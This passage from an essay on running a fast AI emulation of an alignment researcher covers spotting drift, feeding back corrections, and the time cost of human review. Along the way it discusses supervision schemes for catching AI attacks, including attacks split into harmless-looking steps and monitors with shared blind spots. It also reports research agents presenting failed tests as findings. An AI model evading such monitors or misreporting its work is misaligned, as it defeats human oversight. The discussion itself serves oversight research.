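The person may struggle to spot drift by whether the work still sounds like her, since even experts on a philosopher have trouble telling his answers from a machine's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and mixed his answer to each question with four of the model's. Twenty-five experts on his work picked out the real answer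 51% of the time, above the 20% expected from guessing.

GPT-3 is very old, so the researcher should expect a current model to copy her style much better. The experts also had to judge whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether he would have agreed with it. The researcher doesn't have to guess at her own opinions, but she does have to remember them correctly and notice when something has replaced them.

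People can be bad at telling drift from progress. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called *choice blindness*.

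A preference between two strangers' faces doesn't matter much, and the researcher would surely notice if the emulation reversed a position she had defended in print for ten years. She is more likely to miss a change to one of the many small choices she makes during the project. Suppose she says at one meeting that she would rather study fast attacks first, and forty meetings later she reads in a summary that she decided to leave slow attacks out altogether. She may well accept this and give good reasons for it. A dated transcript of what she said at each meeting would protect her better than her memory, and ordinary software could attach the relevant lines to any claim about what she wanted.

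### When authors judged work on their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether researchers can reject work on questions they know well. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on a model for tables of data, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. An author of each paper reviewed the agent's work as if for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

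Both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to the reviewers' own initial approaches. The agents failed later, when they had to decide what to do with those hypotheses. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that a few failed tests can't show that no method would work.

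If the reviewers had checked the agents' work only once, at the start, and looked only at the hypotheses, they would have found little wrong. If a researcher agrees with the emulation's choice of ideas to try, that is weak evidence that the researcher would also agree with its decisions to give up on them. The researcher should therefore ask to see the ideas the emulation has dropped as well as the ones it has kept.

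The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. A researcher with half an hour may therefore help most by saying which of ten known problems is serious enough to justify starting again.

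These agents did not emulate the authors, so the study can't show whether people recognise drift in copies of themselves. Its reviewers also had two advantages the researcher won't have. They had already spent months on the question, but she will often first learn of a problem from the emulation's account of it. And much of what they criticised was bad by anyone's standards, whereas a drifted emulation may do competent work that she wouldn't have done.

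The reviewers may have been biased as well. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher could have the same bias. If she thinks her definition is the natural one, she may mistake a better one for drift.

### Can an imitation learn as its original would?

The emulation can make progress she would endorse only if it learns from new material roughly as she would. The alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 about whether an imitation can do this.

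Wyeth proposed a way to build trustworthy AI in steps. A person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, under rules designed to make bad advice harmless. A new AI learns to imitate what the person and the adviser do together, then takes the person's place and gets a smarter adviser, and the process repeats. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe. He also considered the simpler plan of running a copy of a researcher at ten times the speed. He thought this very promising if the copy stayed faithful over a long run, but worried that it would fall behind the most capable models.

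Byrnes objected that imitation learning captures a snapshot of a person, while people keep changing as they work. Over weeks and months, they become confused by a new subject, practise, and come to understand it. Byrnes doubted that a model could learn this process from examples of people's behaviour. He thought the text a model can hold in its context window is a poor substitute for lasting changes to its weights.

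Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Training another network to copy the finished program's moves is easy. Suppose instead that someone stops AlphaZero's training at grandmaster level, an Elo rating of 2,500, and trains a second network on the record of how it improved up to that point. Byrnes was sure that the second network, with its weights frozen, couldn't continue the improvement up to 3,500, far beyond any human. He thought a person's progress in a new field was similar.

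Branwen thought Byrnes was exaggerating the difficulty, because a language model could write out board positions, look ahead from each one, and correct its estimates in the text. But Branwen's version also trained the model on the corrected estimates. Byrnes replied that this supported his point, since something had to update the weights.

Byrnes then argued that adding such a learning system would undermine the reason for imitating people. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, and then trains further to raise its score. It will soon stop being kind. An emulation that keeps learning by a method other than imitation could lose the researcher's judgment in the same way, and Cohen and Hutter's safety argument would no longer cover it.

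Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too, and in the way that humans do. He wanted to develop better imitation algorithms rather than attach a separate learning system. These algorithms would stay faithful over longer periods, including while the imitated person was learning. He agreed that current methods aren't good enough and that his proposal couldn't be carried out yet. He also agreed at first that the chess experiment would fail, but later said that a future imitation learner could succeed if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

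Byrnes and Wyeth didn't settle the question, but Byrnes's objection seems stronger for existing systems. If he is right, an emulation of the researcher that changes its mind after 400 emulated hours probably hasn't learned the way she does, even if its new view is correct. She should judge that view as she would a stranger's. If Wyeth is right about some future system, that system's change of mind would be some evidence of what she would come to think.

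The builder could test this on her past. The builder would give the emulation her archive up to 2022, then the papers and results she encountered afterwards, in the same order. If its views changed where hers did and nowhere else, that would be evidence that it learns as she does. The underlying model must not have seen her later views in training. Brunet distinguishes copying a person's memories from copying how experience changes that person, and knows of no study that has followed a copy over weeks or months to find out when people detect it.

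### Three standards for one decision

A change may count as drift or progress depending on whether we judge it by what the researcher thinks now, what she would think after catching up on the work, or what she would endorse on reflection. Brunet comes close to the last of these standards when he says the best copy would diverge from the original as the original would have diverged from herself.

Suppose the researcher first defined a successful supervision scheme as one that detects 99% of attacks. At emulated hour 400, the emulation replaces this definition with a limit on total damage, because it has worked out that an AI could split one attack into thousands of harmless-looking steps. The percentage detected would then depend on how one counts attacks.

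| Standard | Her answer | Verdict on the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| What she would say now | She would keep the 99% rule | Drift |
| What she would say after catching up | The argument about counting is right, so she accepts the limit on damage | Progress |
| What she would endorse on reflection | The argument is right, but some damage can't be measured until it is too late, so the scheme also needs a detection rule | Progress in dropping the old rule, drift in relying only on the new one |

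Her present opinion is the quickest standard to obtain, since one blind question is enough. But by this standard every discovery counts as drift, so an emulation that always agreed with her could never teach her anything. It works best where nothing new has come up. For example, if the emulation has begun to accept looser proofs than she does, without having learned anything that would justify them, her present opinion should decide.

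Catching up allows for new evidence, but the time it takes reduces the speedup, and she has to rely on the emulation to tell her what happened. A clever mistake could therefore pass this test, and so could a good argument that leaves out the strongest objection.

The reflective standard defines drift, but she can't apply it directly. She can get closer to it by waiting a few days before deciding and asking a colleague to write the best case against the new definition. In the example, she might need a colleague to notice that some damage can't be measured in time. Reflection may not give a single answer. If she would accept the new definition after reading the emulation's case first, but reject it after reading the colleague's first, she should treat the question as open and tell the emulation not to build on either answer yet.

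She can't do all this for every disagreement, but she can sort most of them by asking what the emulation learned that she didn't know. If it can't name a paper, a result or an argument, the change is probably drift. If it can, the builder can give that item to a fresh copy that hasn't been through the project. If the fresh copy also changes its view, the new information probably caused the change, and she has a reason to spend time catching up. If it doesn't, something else in those 400 hours may have changed the emulation's view, or the fresh copy may lack the background to follow the argument.

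### When the original moves towards the emulation

All three standards assume that the researcher's judgment stays independent of the emulation. But each meeting exposes her to more of its arguments, in her own style, and she may gradually come to agree with it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in people who consult their own emulations.

A simple model shows how a shrinking distance between her views and the emulation's could mislead her. Suppose that at each consultation, her corrections move the emulation 20% of the way towards her, and its arguments move her 5% of the way towards it. Each consultation then closes 25% of the remaining distance, so after ten, only about 6% (0.75¹⁰) of the original distance is left. Her corrections seem to have worked very well, but nearly a fifth of the original distance closed because her own views moved.

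The problem is worse if the emulation keeps drifting. Suppose it drifts a distance δ in the same direction between consultations. The distance just before each meeting then settles at

δ / (a + b)

which is 4δ with these figures. From then on, each meeting moves her by

δ × a / (a + b)

or 0.2δ, in the direction of the drift. At one meeting every 63 emulated hours, she would hold about 23 meetings a week and move about 4.5δ. She would have moved further in a week than the whole distance she ever saw between herself and the emulation, and the disagreement between them would never have grown.

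These fractions are invented, and some of the change in her views may be learning. If the emulation has found a real flaw in the 99% rule, she ought to change her mind. To find out whether the meetings are changing her views for other reasons, she needs a record of what she thought before they began.

Before the project starts, the person could answer 100 questions about the field and lock the answers away. A colleague would randomly choose half of the questions for the emulation never to discuss with her. After a month, she would answer all 100 again. Even without the meetings, she would change some answers, perhaps 20, because nobody is perfectly consistent. But if her answers moved further toward the emulation's on the questions they had discussed than on the others, the meetings would be the likely cause.

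She could then give her reasons for each of those changes to a colleague who has never read the emulation's work. If the reasons convince the colleague, she has probably learned something. If they don't, and she can't say what persuaded her, she should go back to her original answer until she has a better reason to change it.

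## How should corrections be fed back?

When the researcher rejects something the emulation did, her correction has to change what the emulation does next. The builder can add the correction to the text the model reads, which works at once, or train the model on it, which takes longer and is harder to undo. The evidence so far favours adding corrections to the text first and later training the model on the ones that worked.

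Suppose the emulation has been trying to prove that the supervision scheme catches nearly every attack. The scheme uses two supervising models, each of which misses 10% of attacks. The proof assumes that their mistakes are independent, so that together they miss only 1%. The researcher reads this and says, "I would have dropped this line of proof, because its key assumption fails in practice." Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. If the second model misses half of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 5%.

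Her sentence could mean that the emulation should stop this one proof, that nothing in the project should assume mistakes are independent, or that the emulation should check the main assumption of any proof before spending days on it. She might still accept the assumption in a toy example. *Guardian Angels* complains that chatbots respond to a correction with the smallest possible fix and don't work out what it implies. Here that would mean deleting the proof and making the same assumption in the next one. It is worth asking her for one more sentence about where the correction applies, because every method below depends on the answer.

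### Adding it to the prompt

The simplest method is to put a standing rule in the prompt, such as "Don't assume that supervisors make independent mistakes, except in toy examples."

The builder can instead store the whole case, with the proof, her objection and the date, and have a search program add it to the prompt when the emulation works on something similar. This saves space, but it fails if the search doesn't find the case, which might happen if a later argument multiplies two error rates without using the word "independent".

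The system could also work out the correction from her edits, so that she needn't explain it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a method called CIPHER, which does this without changing the model's weights:

1. The agent writes a draft and the user edits it.
2. If the edits are substantial, a language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains them. If the user changed almost nothing, the system keeps the description it had used for that draft.
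3. The system stores the description together with a numerical representation of the task.
4. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges their descriptions into one and adds that to the prompt.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails across 200 rounds, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different preferred style for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and the agent wasn't told which type it had. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those from the other methods they tested.

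A system can infer style from an edit much more easily than it can infer a reason. If the researcher crosses out the proof, the system might wrongly conclude that she dislikes long proofs. Its description of her preferences is in plain language, so she can at least read and fix it.

Some corrections should also expire. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a user's lasting preferences separate from those that matter only in the current session. "Stop this proof" should expire when the session ends, but the rule about independent mistakes should last at least as long as the project.

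### Turchin's model of himself

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how Alexey Turchin has corrected an emulation of himself this way. The prompt starts with about 30 general rules for running any person's model. Next come a file of facts about Turchin, which had grown to roughly 300,000 tokens by summer 2024, and a memory file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries from the previous 15 years. Some of the best models at the time could take in only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so their prompts had to omit the diaries and part of the facts.

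Turchin tested the model with a mixture of standard and random questions. If it got a fact wrong, he added facts. If it got his manner wrong, he added a sample of his writing or a rule, such as an instruction to be less rude. His project page lists more than 400 rules about his character and memories, and mentions a list of words he wouldn't use, which he adds to whenever the model uses a new one. He could do several rounds of correction in a day.

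After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that his model got 70% of facts and 20% of his style right, and that it produced almost no brilliant insights. He showed samples to only two friends. The newer guide *OpenSideloading*, last updated in November 2025, puts the method's accuracy on facts at up to nearly 100%, but still calls the jokes weak and the insights limited. It doesn't include new scores for Turchin's own model.

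The insights, which a researcher needs most, improved least. That may be because facts are easier to write down. Turchin could correct a teacher's name in one line, but no line he added taught the model to have his ideas. The correction about the proof falls between the two, because it concerns judgment but she can state the reason for it.

*Sideloading* also lists problems that adding more rules might not solve. The model often failed to follow subtle instructions. A minor memory placed among the main facts came up too often in its answers, so a prominent rule about independent mistakes might also appear in arguments where it is irrelevant. Identical prompts sometimes produced answers of very different quality, so one good answer after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked.

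In 2026 Turchin used a coding agent to build a more elaborate emulation, of his friend Igor Kiriluk, who had died in 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes it, partly in a system overview that the agent wrote. Friends and Kiriluk's mother correct the emulation, since he can't. Someone told an early version that one of his articles had come out months earlier. It acknowledged this, but in later conversations it kept saying that he ought to finish the article, which the archive still listed as unfinished.

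The solution was a separate file of current facts, which the system updates after every conversation and loads before the archive so that it takes precedence. Turchin reports that the emulation still often forgets things and needs manual corrections every day.

The researcher's archive may cause the same problem. If she assumed in three of her old papers that mistakes are independent, the emulation has three examples of that assumption and one remark against it. Her corrections should therefore load first, with their dates and an instruction that they override older material.

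### Reading a rule and following it

Even when a correction is in front of the model, the model may not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often this happens with coding agents. They took 32 very long records of people working with agents and found 142 cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up its temporary files. The tasks didn't mention the preference. Six models attempted them with different kinds of help:

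| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions for when each applies and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made almost no difference, so finding the right rule in a long list wasn't the agents' main difficulty. Sometimes an agent repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it, and sometimes it treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

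The system that Zhou and colleagues built, also called TellOnce, tries to fix this by turning corrections into checks. A language model decides whether a remark should last beyond the current task and where it applies, then compares it with the existing rules. If the meaning is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Otherwise, the system writes a check where it can and tests it on invented examples of obeying and breaking the rule. A separate model call labels these examples without seeing the expected labels, and the system uses the check only if the labels match. While the agent works, a check can block an action or send a draft back for revision.

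Zhou and colleagues also tested the full system with simulated users, who corrected the agent on some tasks and then gave no corrections on new ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the ClawArena benchmark, the agent broke 39% of the preferences that applied, compared with 82% for the strongest alternative and 100% for an agent with no memory. On travel planning, the rates were 13%, 16% and 56%, so the advantage over the alternative was small. Task performance stayed about the same.

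No simple program can check whether an assumption fails in practice. But a second model could check whether each new argument multiplies the supervisors' error rates and, if so, whether it includes a reason for doing so. This is a narrower question than "Would she accept this proof?", so the second model is more likely to answer it correctly. The preferences in these experiments were far simpler than a researcher's judgments, so the 70% figure may well be too optimistic for an emulation.

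### Training on the correction

Fine-tuning can use the same remark in several ways.

The builder can turn the correction into a training example. The context is the state of the project just before the emulation continued with the proof, and the target is what the researcher says she would have done, with her reason. Training then raises the probability of her answer in that context, as in the sum at the start. DAgger collects its examples this way.

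Or the builder can make a pair, with her choice to drop the proof as the preferred continuation and the emulation's choice to go on as the rejected one. A common method for training on pairs, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p_w(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p_w(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred continuation and y⁻ the rejected one. The model gives each a probability p₀ before training and p_w with its current weights. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

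A pair includes the emulation's mistake, which a plain example leaves out. But the loss depends only on how the probability of her correction changes relative to that of the mistake. Suppose the emulation starts with a 20% chance of dropping the proof, as she wanted, and an 80% chance of going on. If training cuts these to 10% and 20%, the loss goes down, even though the emulation is now less likely to drop the proof. The other 70% has gone to responses that neither she nor the emulation suggested.

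*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses using an edit as a training example, a preference pair or a reward. The reward would be higher the less the user had to change. That suits a draft the emulated person has edited line by line, but if she rejects a proof, the score doesn't include her reason.

In *dynamic evaluation*, which Branwen favours, the model keeps training to predict the next word of new text as the text arrives. This doesn't need special examples, and an answer from the researcher changes the weights soon after she gives it. Branwen estimates that it takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary use, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much as producing the text.

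Between two meetings, the emulation writes about 340,000 words. If the researcher then dictates 400 words of corrections, they make up about 0.1% of the new text. Training on all of it would mostly teach the emulation to imitate itself, including its drift. The builder should therefore train it to produce only her words and passages she has approved, and use the rest as context.

One person supplies very few corrections. At 23 meetings a week and five corrections a meeting, the researcher would make 115 a week. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, note that a model often needs hundreds to thousands of examples before fine-tuning generalises well. She would reach the lower end of that range in a few weeks, but only by counting corrections on every subject together, since she might mention independent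 mistakes only once.

### Which method generalises better?

Lampinen and colleagues gave a model new information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that went slightly beyond that information. In one test, sentences about fictional celebrities put the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and the question gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly always right when the sentences were in its prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

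If the emulation had a similar weakness, it might learn from training that this proof fails because supervisors share blind spots. But when asked which of the project's arguments would be undermined by shared blind spots, it might not name this proof.

The prompt also did better, though by less, in most of the other tests, which required the model to reverse comparisons between invented things, draw conclusions from two statements, and answer questions about a made-up hierarchy of animals and objects. The model had trouble with both methods when it was told only which larger group a category belonged to. In a preliminary experiment, the model learned an invented procedure resembling the calculation of a derivative, then had to combine the rules in new ways. This test is perhaps the closest to teaching someone's way of working. The prompt again did better, especially with few examples.

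Fine-tuning caught up with putting the original data in the prompt, and in many cases did better, when Lampinen and colleagues first had a language model expand the training data. The model restated each sentence, so "A is taller than B" also produced "B is shorter than A". It was also given all the data at once and prompted to infer what followed from each document when combined with the others. Branwen's explanation is that ordinary training stores a fact along one path, which works only if a later question resembles the original sentence, and that restatements create more paths to the fact.

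These experiments used many nonsense words and only one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. More importantly, nearly all the questions had answers that followed logically, whereas "I would have dropped this proof" doesn't logically imply that she would drop another one. If a model misreads her as banning the assumption everywhere and writes 50 restatements, training on them will firmly teach the emulation the wrong lesson. She should read at least a few of the restatements, particularly any that describe exceptions.

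Putting corrections in the prompt also has limits. At 100 tokens each, 115 corrections a week would add about 600,000 tokens a year, more than half of a million-token window. Lampinen and colleagues saw the model get worse as the prompt grew, and for their largest datasets they used only an eighth of the documents. Merging and deleting old rules, as TellOnce does, would slow the prompt's growth.

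The methods also differ in how fast they work and how easily the builder can undo them:

| Method | Takes effect | Lasts | Carries over to new cases | To undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | When the model next reads its prompt | As long as it stays in the prompt | Fairly well, if the model follows it | Delete the line | The emulation ignores it or applies it too widely |
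| Stored case | When the search next finds it | As long as the case is on file | Only to cases the search recognises | Delete the case | Nobody notices when the search misses it |
| Preference inferred from an edit | On the next similar task | As long as the description is on file | Depends on guessing the reason correctly | Rewrite the description | A wrong guess affects later work |
| Training on examples or pairs | After training and testing | Until later training weakens it | Poorly from a few examples, better with restatements | Restore the old weights | Unrelated behaviour changes |
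| Dynamic evaluation | After the next update | Until later training weakens it | Probably much like other fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | The emulation trains on its own drift |

Restoring old weights also removes everything else the model learned in the same round. If one of 115 corrections was wrong, the builder has to retrain from the earlier weights on the other 114.

### Is it a waste of time to correct a frozen model?

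Branwen argues that an hour spent correcting a model whose weights don't change is "an hour down the drain", because the model will make the same mistake in the next session. He says he could change the software around the model instead, but calls this clumsy. Every added instruction also takes up room in the prompt and may backfire.

The results from Zhou and colleagues count against the strong version of this claim. Their rules and checks more than doubled the share of preferences that agents followed, without changing the weights. Branwen finds this kind of surrounding software clumsy, but it now seems to work better than he suggests, at least for simple preferences. However, about 30% of the preferences still had no effect, and a researcher who had to repeat three corrections in ten would understandably feel she was wasting some of her time.

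Branwen's deeper argument is that a prompt mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Experiments on cleaning up files don't test that, because any good coding agent can delete a file. Turchin's model had his facts but almost none of his insights. That result fits Branwen's view better, but it also fits other explanations, such as the weakness of the 2024 models.

The evidence for changing the weights is also incomplete. When a model trains on new material, it can lose older abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Branwen considers it largely solved by using large models and mixing in some old data, perhaps as little as 5%. The studies he cites date from 2022 to 2024 and weren't about copies of people. A copy could keep its general abilities and still lose some of the researcher's earlier judgments. The builder would have to test for that separately, using decisions the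 researcher made before the training.

Training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the examples. Branwen mentions signs that fine-tuning a model only to be helpful may cause *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Gao and colleagues add that developers usually test a model's safety before release, and that those results may no longer hold after fine-tuning. This is a serious drawback for an emulation that helps decide whether other AI systems are safe.

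Turchin chose prompts for more practical reasons. He estimates that developers usually don't let customers fine-tune their best models for a year or two, and a fine-tuned model ties the emulation to one company's product. The researcher can move a file of rules to a better model the day it comes out. To deal with this, Branwen would keep every exchange in a permanent log and train each new model on it. The researcher should keep such a log either way, since it takes little effort and works with both methods.

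Nobody appears to have corrected an emulation of a living researcher both through the prompt and through training, and compared the results. On present evidence, a correction in the prompt has a good chance of working if something checks that the emulation follows it. Training is riskier, but it may be the only way to pass on judgment that the researcher can't state as a rule.

### What to do with the work since the drift began

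A correction changes what the emulation does next but doesn't repair the work it has already done. Suppose that 33 emulated hours before the meeting, the emulation began assuming that mistakes are independent. The researcher could have it fix the affected parts, or return all the files to the version she last approved.

Patching keeps the work that doesn't depend on the mistaken assumption, but it may miss some that does. If 30% of the 33 hours of work depends on the assumption, redoing only that part takes about 10 hours and saves 23. But if the patch misses an argument that relies on the assumption, the error may spoil all 63 hours of work up to the next meeting. Patching is therefore better on average if the chance of missing an error that serious is below about 37% (23/63).

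The emulation should record which other claims each claim relies on. When the person corrects an assumption, ordinary software can then list everything that depends on it. The list will be incomplete if the emulation used the assumption without recording it, so a separate model should also search the text for uses of the assumption.

Going back to the approved version is safer when drift has affected the whole project, for example through looser standards of proof. It also takes little time. Even if nobody can tell when the drift began and the emulation loses all 63 hours of work since the last meeting, it can redo that work in 76 minutes. She must have reviewed the approved version herself, since a drifted emulation might approve its own drift.

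The emulation's context still contains hours of reasoning that assumed mistakes were independent, which may lead it to make the same assumption again. The builder can avoid this by starting a fresh copy with written notes on the project but no memory of working on it. The fresh copy can also do the patching.

The notes should include the definitions and results she has approved, her corrections in her own words, and the approaches that failed and why. If the notes leave out the failed proof, the fresh copy may well try it again. They shouldn't include the old copy's account of what she wants, because that could pass the old copy's drift on to the fresh one.

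The builder could also start a fresh copy after every meeting, whether or not she found anything wrong. No copy would then work for more than 63 hours, so drift could build up over longer periods only through the notes and files, which she and the checking programs can inspect. Each fresh copy would lack any understanding that nobody had written down. That could be a real loss during a difficult proof, so the builder might let one copy continue until the proof is finished. If the weights have changed since the drift began, the fresh copy also needs the earlier weights.

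### Reaching the other copies

Many copies of a fast emulation will probably run at once. If 20 copies are working and a correction takes ten minutes to reach them, each does more than eight emulated hours of work in the meantime, for a total of about 167 hours.

When a correction is a standing rule, the builder can put it in a shared file that every copy reads before each new step. The file has to exist outside the conversation, because software that shortens a long conversation to fit the context window may remove an instruction. Branwen gives an example of an agent that lost an instruction not to delete the user's emails when its conversation was shortened. The builder also needs to interrupt any copy that is halfway through an argument and tell it to check what it has already written. Otherwise it may accept the new rule and still build on the old result.

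Not every copy needs every correction. "Stop this proof" applies to one copy, while the rule about independent mistakes applies to every copy working on the scheme, though perhaps not to one building a toy example. Each rule should therefore include where it applies, and each piece of work should include which version of the rules the copy had. The builder can then find all the work done before a correction.

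The copies shouldn't be able to correct one another in the same way. In the Kiriluk system, only six people count as trusted sources, each with a confidence weight between 0.8 and 1. Here, the researcher should be the only one. If copies could add their own conclusions to the shared file, one that had drifted could spread its drift to the other 19.

With fine-tuning, the builder should train one set of weights and distribute it. If each copy trained on its own conversations, there would soon be 20 slightly different researchers and no simple way to combine what they had learned. The builder should give the new weights to two or three copies first and keep the others on the old ones. If the two groups start to disagree on questions unrelated to the corrections, the training probably had unintended effects.

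### Prompt first, training later

The following procedure combines these methods. As far as anyone has reported, it is untested as a whole.

1. At the meeting, the system records the researcher's exact words and the decision they refer to. It asks her where the correction applies and whether there are exceptions.
2. The correction becomes a rule in the shared file, with a check if possible. A fresh copy repairs the affected work.
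3. The builder compares the emulation's answers with and without the week's new rules, using questions the researcher has answered blind. Those answers must not be in the prompt or the training data.
4. Rules that help stay in the prompt. After at least two weeks, the researcher confirms the ones she still agrees with.
5. A language model writes restatements and consequences of the confirmed corrections. The researcher reads a sample. The builder trains a new version on these, mixed with older material, and saves the old weights.
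6. On newer blind answers, the builder compares the new version without the rules to the old version with them. The new version also has to pass the original safety tests and reproduce her earlier decisions.
7. If it does at least as well, a few copies switch to it, and then the rest. If it doesn't, the rules stay in the prompt and the builder discards the new weights.

The third step needs few extra questions if the researcher already answers three blind questions at each meeting, which gives 69 answers a week over 23 meetings. If one question per meeting is about a situation that a recent correction should affect, 23 of those answers show whether the corrections work, and the other 46 show whether they do harm.

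Suppose the new rules raise the emulation's agreement with her from 9 to 17 of the 23 questions, while its score on the other 46 goes from 36 to 35. If eight answers changed to match hers and none changed the other way, this is very unlikely to be luck, since the chance of eight coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 256. But if the score on the other 46 had dropped from 36 to 28, the emulation would be applying the rules where they don't belong. For the proof, a good question to test for this would be a toy example in which she accepts independent mistakes. The builder should run each question several times, because the same prompt can give different answers.

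The two-week wait is there because people don't always give the same answer twice, as the repeated survey showed. A rule she regrets is quick to delete before it is trained into the weights along with a hundred others, but removing it afterward takes another round of training and testing.

Many corrections shouldn't be used for training. An instruction like "Stop this proof" has no further use once the proof has stopped, and a rule about one scheme may be wrong for the next. The best corrections to train on are judgments that recur in different forms. For example, she might have rejected a proof about independent mistakes, an experiment on unrealistically small models and a cost estimate that nobody had checked. No single rule covers all three, but training on them might teach the emulation what they have in common, and the next few weeks of blind answers would show whether it had learned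 it.

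## How much of the person's time can this take before the speedup is gone?

A *blocking* consultation takes the emulation's time as well as the researcher's, because the emulation stops until she has finished. If she meets it too often or keeps it waiting too long, an emulation that thinks 50 times as fast as she does can end up working more slowly than she does.

### A ceiling that speed can't raise

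Suppose the emulation works at *s* times her speed and stops after every τ emulated hours. She takes *w* hours to become available and *r* hours to review the work. The work itself takes τ/s hours of clock time, so if the emulation never drifts, the speedup is

τ / (τ/s + r + w)

A faster model shrinks only τ/s. Even if that fell to zero, the speedup couldn't exceed

τ / (r + w)

Suppose an emulation runs at 50 times the person's speed and stops for a half-hour review with her after every 8 emulated hours, one of her working days. If she is always free, each 8 hours of work takes 0.66 hours including the review, a speedup of about 12. With half-hour reviews, the speedup can't exceed 16 however fast the emulation runs. Doubling the emulation's speed to 100 times hers raises the speedup only to about 14, while keeping the original speed and cutting the review to 15 minutes raises it to nearly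 20.

If each consultation starts 12 hours late, perhaps because she is asleep, the speedup falls to 8/12.66, or about 0.6. Hour for hour, she would be faster doing the work herself. The emulation would still finish about 15 emulated hours of work in 24 hours, more than the eight she works, but it could have finished 1,200 without consulting her.

Suppose an emulation runs s times as fast as the person, and pauses for each consultation while it waits w hours for the person and then uses r hours of their time. To break even with the person's speed, it must do (r + w) × s/(s − 1) emulated hours of work between consultations. For a fast emulation, this is barely more than r + w, the clock time each consultation takes. To keep half its full speed, it must work s(r + w) emulated hours between consultations. At 50 times the person's speed, with half an hour of their time per consultation, that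 is 25 hours with no wait and 625 with a 12-hour wait.

This is close to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from parallel computing. If a share *p* of a job can be split among N processors and the rest can't, then, as Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, writes it, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating a design takes 20% of the total time. Making that stage 20 times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and making it infinitely fast gives 1.25.

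For the emulation, (r + w)/τ takes the place of 1 − p in Amdahl's law. The slow part in Amdahl's law was always in the job, so faster processors can't slow the job down. But consultations are extra work that the researcher wouldn't need if she worked alone, so the speedup can fall below 1.

*Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster generator may save no time if its output was already waiting for a review slot. Fixed appointments with an emulation can have the same effect. Suppose the researcher meets her emulation every morning from 9:00 to 9:30, and it then works for 63 emulated hours before stopping. It finishes at about 10:45. An emulation twice as fast finishes at about 10:10, but either one then waits until the next morning.

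Other parts of research may be slow too. If a tenth of her work, such as experiments on people or long training runs, had to run at its old speed, an emulation running at 50 times her speed would be only 8.5 times as fast overall, before counting any time she spends reviewing. Her own project is mostly argument, so this should slow it less than most.

### The price of waiting when the emulation drifts

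Without drift, she could raise the ceiling as far as she liked by meeting less often. Drift prevents that. Suppose again that the emulation drifts once per 100 emulated hours on average (λ = 0.01) and that she discards everything it did after drifting. The speedup becomes

[(1 − e^(−λτ)) / λ] / (τ/s + r + w)

The square-root rule approximates the best interval when the wait is short. The exact results, for a speed of 50 and half-hour reviews, are:

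| Wait before each review | Best interval, in emulated hours | Speedup | Ceiling for an infinitely fast emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 102 | 18 | 67 |
| 4 hours | 157 | 10 | 22 |
| 12 hours | 225 | 5 | 8 |
| 64 hours (a weekend) | 361 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

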